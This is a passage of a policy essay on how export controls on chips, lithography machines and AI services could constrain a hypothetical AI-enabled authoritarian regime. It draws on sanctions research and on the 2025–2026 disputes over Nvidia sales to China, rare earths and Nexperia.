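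**The smallest sensible fab is far too big for a small state.** Suppose the imagined regime wanted 3,700 Ascend 950s, roughly equal to its 1,850 H100s. Each chip has two dies, so at 50 good dies per wafer it would need about 150 wafers. TSMC originally planned to spend $12 billion on its first Arizona fab, which would process 20,000 wafers a month. The regime's whole order is less than six hours of that output, and replacing 3 per cent of the chips each year would take about five wafers. A ruler might accept the waste and build a small pilot line instead, but even that needs nearly every type of machine that a full fab uses. Imec, a Belgian research institute, is spending €2.5 billion on its newest pilot line, with ASML's help.

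**An AI that designed the regime's chips would itself need chips to run on.** If the regime devoted a spare stock of 1,850 H100s to engineering, it could run about 2,700 copies of a model like DeepSeek-R1 at chatbot speed, or more at lower speeds. By comparison, ASML alone employs more than 40,000 people. No model of that kind is publicly known to have designed a lithography machine, and a stronger model would probably need more computing per copy. Countries that already have a chip industry are best placed to use AI for this work. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, more than 12,000 times the regime's spare stock.

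The AI Frontiers argument is strongest for products that a country already makes. An automated economy can double its drone output by doubling its drone factories, but it cannot expand lithography production this way if it has no lithography industry.

### Five and fifteen years

The table gives a judgement for each of three kinds of state under an embargo on advanced chips and the machines that make them. The judgements assume that these states can still import raw materials and common parts, and that AI helps engineers without replacing them.

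| State | After five years | After fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| Small: 10 million people, some industry | Repairs its machines and assembles drones from imported parts | Makes its own drone motors and some battery cells, and imports all its chips |
| Middle: 50 to 150 million people with car and arms industries, such as Iran or Russia | Makes most of a drone except the electronics, and some mature chips if it already has a fab | Makes mature chips, partly on its own machines, and possibly weak accelerators for speech and faces |
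| Continental: China | Makes over a million accelerators a year with Chinese memory, on many foreign machines | Makes 7-nanometre accelerators with almost no foreign machines, and more likely than not has EUV |

Russia is in the middle row despite its size, because territory doesn't help much with chipmaking. India might reach the continental row eventually, but its first large fab depends on a Taiwanese partner.

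The fifteen-year estimate for the middle states is the least certain. Russia could build a crude listening system without foreign accelerators if its 28-nanometre plans succeed, but its record with packaging and lithography suggests those plans will run late.

If AI doubled industrial output every year, China might reach in five or six years the position it would otherwise reach in fifteen. The small state would gain much less, unless a country with a chip industry chose to share its AI and its machines. The small state also has the least reason to try making its own chips, since a ruler with $100 million would do better to spend it on a second set of accelerators than to put it towards a fab.

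## Would supplier states use this power, and when would it still work?

Once a ruler has a second set of accelerators, an embargo might take decades to hurt him. Foreign governments therefore have much more power before the sale than after it. But to use that power in time, they have to act against a paying customer who may not have done anything wrong yet.

### Before, during and after a takeover

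Before a takeover, the future AI-ruled state is an ordinary buyer and has to accept the seller's terms. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that when the US government began licensing Nvidia's H200 accelerators for China in January 2026, it capped shipments at half of what American customers bought for domestic use and required independent tests in the United States. Conditions can also apply after the sale. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the November 2026 rule on rented computing, a foreign data centre may need American permission if it later starts giving Chinese companies more than the permitted amount of computing, even on chips it has already installed. A similar rule could cover a buyer who gave his chips to the secret police, but the only penalty he noticed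 might be losing the next delivery.

The most useful condition would limit the buyer's reserve. If the imagined regime of 10 million people could own only 5 per cent more accelerators than it needed, and lost 3 per cent a year, a ban would cause a shortage after

T = ln 1.05 / 0.03 ≈ 1.6 years

With double the stock, the same ban would take 23 years to work. But to set such a limit, the supplier would have to know how many chips the ruler needed and count those he could seize from banks and universities.

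Suppliers also can't tell in advance which customer will have a coup, so they would have to impose these terms on friendly governments too, and those governments want the opposite. Gupta proposes contracts that forbid AI companies to withdraw a service unilaterally during a conflict and oblige them to disclose changes in a model's abilities. A contract that protected an elected government's army in this way would equally protect a ruler who seized that army.

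During a takeover, a supplier can act fastest by withdrawing services. The order against Fable 5 took effect the same day, and a plotter who used a foreign model to direct his drones could lose it when he most needed it. A provider can also degrade a service without openly withdrawing it. Gupta describes a "soft kill switch", in which the provider slows responses, lowers a model's accuracy or substitutes an older version, and can plausibly deny having done so.

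Governments can take much longer to decide. In July 2013 Egypt's army removed the elected president. American law bars most aid to a government brought to power by a military coup, but the Obama administration declined to decide whether this was a coup. It waited until October to hold back F-16 fighters, Apache helicopters and tank parts. In February 2015 Egypt ordered 24 Rafale fighters from France. The next month the administration released the equipment it was still holding back, although the general who had led the takeover was now president.

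A takeover through machines might be harder still to recognise. The ruler could already hold office legally and simply stop needing anyone's cooperation.

| Moment | What suppliers can do | How fast it works | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Limit stocks, sell in batches, require licences | At the next delivery | The buyer still looks like a normal customer |
| During | Withdraw models, rented computing and satellite links | Within hours or days | Governments hesitate to call it a coup |
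| After | Refuse new machines and parts | Months for drones, years for accelerators | The ruler has stocks and other sellers |

After a takeover, a ban on new machines would also stop the ruler from expanding his system, which could hurt him before anything wore out.

### Why a threat can work better than carrying it out

Sanctions have a poor reputation partly because people judge them by the cases in which a government actually imposed them. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, points out that a target that would rather concede than endure sanctions has reason to concede before they begin, so governments mostly end up imposing them on targets that had already decided to hold out. His statistics support this, but they cover disputes over economic and regulatory policy, which matter much less to a ruler than staying in power.

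The reasoning fits in one line. Let *C* be what a concession would cost the ruler, *H* the harm a cut-off would do him, and *p* the probability, in his view, that the supplier will go through with it. He concedes if

pH > C

Suppose, using invented numbers, that freeing some prisoners would do the ruler 20 units of harm and a cut-off would do him 50. If he thinks a refusal is 60 per cent likely to bring a cut-off, the expected harm from refusing is 30, so he frees them. If he first doubles his stock of chips and so halves the harm from a cut-off, the expected harm falls to 15 and he refuses. It also falls to 15 if his stock is unchanged but he thinks a cut-off is only 30 per cent likely because the supplier has bluffed before.

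If the supplier cuts off supplies, its bargaining position weakens over time. The ruler pays to find other sources, and once he has them, an offer to resume supplies is worth little to him.

*Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, by Walentek and colleagues, finds that threats work much better when they would cost the target more. Threats also become more effective relative to imposed sanctions when there is less uncertainty between the two states, and when backing down would do the threatening leader more political damage at home. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* cites similar evidence that threats of severe costs are far more effective. By these standards, an AI-ruled state with no stockpile and a single supplier would be an unusually good target.

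But a warning also gives the ruler time to stockpile. Chinese companies used the time they had before the American controls of December 2024 to stock up on high-bandwidth memory. A warning does little to weaken a threat to withdraw a service, such as a satellite link, because services can't be stockpiled. A threat to stop selling chips works best if the supplier has already kept the buyer's stock small.

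Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, models how expectations of future conflict affect both sides of a sanctions dispute. In his model, a government that expects frequent conflict is more willing to use sanctions, but a target that expects it concedes less, because giving way now would weaken it in the next dispute. A ruler on bad terms with his supplier would also start stockpiling on his first day in office, without waiting for a warning.

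Much also depends on what the supplier asks for. In EconoFact's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024), Drezner's example of a successful exchange is Israel's decision to attend the 1991 Madrid peace conference while Washington was holding back loan guarantees. He contrasts this with CoCom, the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet Union, which came with no real demand. A ruler might free prisoners to keep his deliveries, but he would hardly give up power, because *C* would then be everything he has.

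### The dispute over H20 and H200 chips

China is the one large case in which a supplier tried to keep a buyer dependent by selling to it. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July after lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the United States wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the remark so angered Chinese officials that they quickly told developers not to buy the H20. Beijing also cited security concerns. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Nvidia stopped making the chip and was left with about 700,000 it could not deliver.

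In December 2025 Trump approved sales of Nvidia's much stronger H200 chip to China. His AI adviser, David Sacks, said the plan had been to take customers from Huawei by selling China older chips. *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance* (Eastland, 2025) reports that within days Sacks said, "They're rejecting our chips," and suspected that Beijing had figured out the plan. China was then considering up to $70 billion in new support for its chipmakers.

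The case against the sales is that the buyer takes the chips and still builds its own industry. Bresnick, writing for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Beijing expects Washington to cut it off eventually, whatever the current policy, so pausing the controls doesn't reduce its spending on domestic chips. He reports that officials told data centres to get more than half their chips from Chinese makers, and told AI developers to use Chinese chips for inference and consider H200s for advanced research. He argues that sales help China through the years when its own chips are too few and too weak. He wants strict controls but expects them only to gain time.

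Chinese companies' behavior in 2026 fits Bresnick's account better than Lutnick's. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while Beijing kept out most other H200s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to a Reuters report cited in Channel NewsAsia's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The companies wanted American hardware, but their government rationed the kind that would compete most directly with Huawei's.

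On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and its other licensed data-centre chips of that generation to China. It gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already largely refused the H200, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

China became dependent on rented chips. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027. When the November rule restricted those rentals, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. A supplier that wants a lasting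 hold over a customer should therefore rent out computing and sell as few chips as it can.

Unlike China, a small AI-ruled state can't build accelerators, so buying them wouldn't bring it closer to producing its own. But it needs so few that one large sale could make it independent of suppliers for many years.

### Lost sales and rival suppliers

Companies that lose sales to export controls lobby against them, and sometimes succeed. Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got the Gain AI Act removed from the defence bill. The act would have given American companies priority over Chinese ones in buying AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year.

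The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that total revenue would not change because the company had a backlog of demand. The same rule would meet much stronger opposition if demand slumped. Losing sales to a small police state could never cost Nvidia this much, so the company would have little reason to fight for the right to supply it.

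The presence of a rival supplier is a better reason to hold back. Washington released Egypt's jets soon after France had sold Egypt some of its own, and Huawei could now offer a similar alternative for accelerators. If the ruler can switch, a supplier that cuts him off loses its sales and influence, while the regime keeps its machines. A similar rivalry already affects drones. In August 2026 China tightened its export controls on drones and key components in retaliation for American restrictions, according to the state-run China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). A ruler on good terms with Beijing could hope for an exemption, but would then be indebted to Beijing.

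### Rare earths

In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements, and the magnets made from them, to any country. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May because it lacked magnets. By early June several European suppliers of car parts had stopped production lines, and their trade association, CLEPA, said Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of the licence applications.

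China went much further on 9 October. Under its new rules, foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export any product containing more than 0.1 per cent Chinese rare-earth materials, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). The US rule on foreign-made chips works in much the same way. Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on critical software. After he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, China suspended the October rules for a year. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) adds that the United States reportedly agreed in return to delay its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company.

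Beijing gave up very little by suspending the rules. The April licensing requirements stayed in force. Beijing also suspended a ban on selling gallium to the United States, but exporters still needed approval for each sale. China supplied 99 per cent of gallium in 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025), no large Western source was likely within twelve months.

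The two governments then kept to an unspoken bargain in which Washington added no new technology controls and China kept exporting minerals. The American chip rule of 16 November 2026 broke it. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to the state-run Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that, eight days after the rule came out, the ministry extended its suspension of the gallium ban by two months, to 27 January 2027. The trade truce ends on 10 January. The short extension let Beijing keep the ban available as a threat without facing the consequences of using it.

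The threat weakens as buyers prepare. Companies were likely to use the first suspension to stockpile and look for other sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would have all the rare earths it needed in ten months, which is hard to believe given how long mines take to open.

Retaliation of this kind can hurt a supplier state long before its embargo has any effect. The magnet shortage stopped car plants within weeks, whereas a ban on accelerators might take years to weaken a regime with spares. No small AI-ruled state could retaliate like this by itself, but if China protected it, a government considering an embargo would have to weigh the risk to its own factories.

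### Nexperia after the seizure

At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government took the chipmaker Nexperia from its Chinese owner, Wingtech, citing economic security. On 4 October, Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Dongguan plant, which handled about 70 per cent of the company's shipments. Maruccia reports in *Geopolitical tensions around Nexperia's chip supply chain* that carmakers soon warned they had only a few weeks of chips left. China eased its ban in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order that month after talks.

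The governments stepped back, but the company stayed split. Its Dutch headquarters stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan, and in March 2026 the Chinese arm accused it of disabling the office accounts of every employee in China, as ARY News' *China warns of global chip shortages as Nexperia dispute escalates again* (2026) reports. Each side also began replacing the other. The Dutch side planned a $300 million expansion of a Malaysian plant and aimed to move 90 per cent of production sourcing out of China by mid-2026, according to Jacobs in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*. The Chinese side began looking for other wafers in late 2025. By September 2026 its head was claiming that the Dongguan plant was running again, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). He had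 reason to exaggerate, but in November Nexperia sued Wingtech and three others for $2 billion over a competing supply chain in China, according to Li (2026) in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*.

Beijing's export ban worked within weeks, but a second ban might work less well. The banned chips were cheap and mature, and replacing a supplier of accelerators would take far longer.

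### If the AI-ruled state is the United States or China

Drezner's slides for a seminar at MIT describe great powers as the states most able and willing to resist sanctions. The United States has 34 times as many people as the imagined country, so under the same assumptions its ruler could listen to and watch them with about 63,000 H100s. Nvidia will probably ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s this year. A ruler of China would need about 260,000, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that the country had some 2 million by the end of 2025. Either ruler could keep policing his own people for many years under any embargo.

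Other countries could still stop most of the growth in his computing power. The times below are rough judgements.

| Country | What it could withhold | How soon it would matter | What it would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's machines, parts and engineers | Fabs lose output over months | American parts for ASML's machines, Chinese rare earths |
| Japan | Photoresist, silicon wafers, coating machines | Fabs stop within a year as photoresist expires | American military protection, Chinese rare earths |
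| Taiwan | New processors from TSMC | New accelerators become scarce within weeks or months | American arms, or a Chinese blockade |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Assembly slows once stocks run out | American troops, or its factories in China |

An American ruler would have the most to lose. He could seize TSMC's Arizona factory, which makes some of Nvidia's processors, but it would still need Dutch servicing, Japanese chemicals and Asian memory. Even Micron, an American company, makes most of its working memory in Taiwan and Japan. Suppose the United States had 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, an embargo stopped its growth completely, and the rest of the world's computing power doubled each year. The other countries together would overtake it after log₂(70/30), or about 1.2 years. A ruler who feared foreign armies or wanted to dominate other countries would take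 that seriously.

But the others could hardly keep doubling, because their factories also depend on American chip designs, design software and tools. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources developed in San Diego, and TSMC gets about three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers. A complete break would slow both sides, and the four governments would risk damaging their economies and losing their main military protector.

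They would also lack a leader. The United States has organised the embargo on China, and it pushes reluctant allies by threatening to apply American law to their companies. If the United States were the target, someone else would have to keep the four united while the ruler offered each of them a separate deal. A joint refusal to supply him would have the best chance of working in the first weeks, when it might influence American officials and officers who were still deciding whether to obey him.

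The United States and its allies have already used much of this power against China, by restricting its access to extreme ultraviolet machines, advanced memory and TSMC's best processes. The main things they could still withhold are older lithography machines, servicing for tools already in Chinese fabs, equipment for stacking circuits, and ordinary chips and chemicals. Withholding all of these would slow Huawei within months, but the allies know how China might retaliate. In 2010 China held up rare-earth shipments to Japan for about two months during a dispute over a fishing-boat captain. In 2017 it closed most of the Lotte Mart shops in China after their South Korean owner provided land for an American missile-defence system.

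The allies already withhold so much that they might get more from a Chinese ruler by offering to lift a ban than by adding another. The most valuable thing they could offer is an extreme ultraviolet machine. It would let him make better chips, but he would need ASML's engineers to keep it running, so the Dutch government could still cut off that support if he broke the deal.
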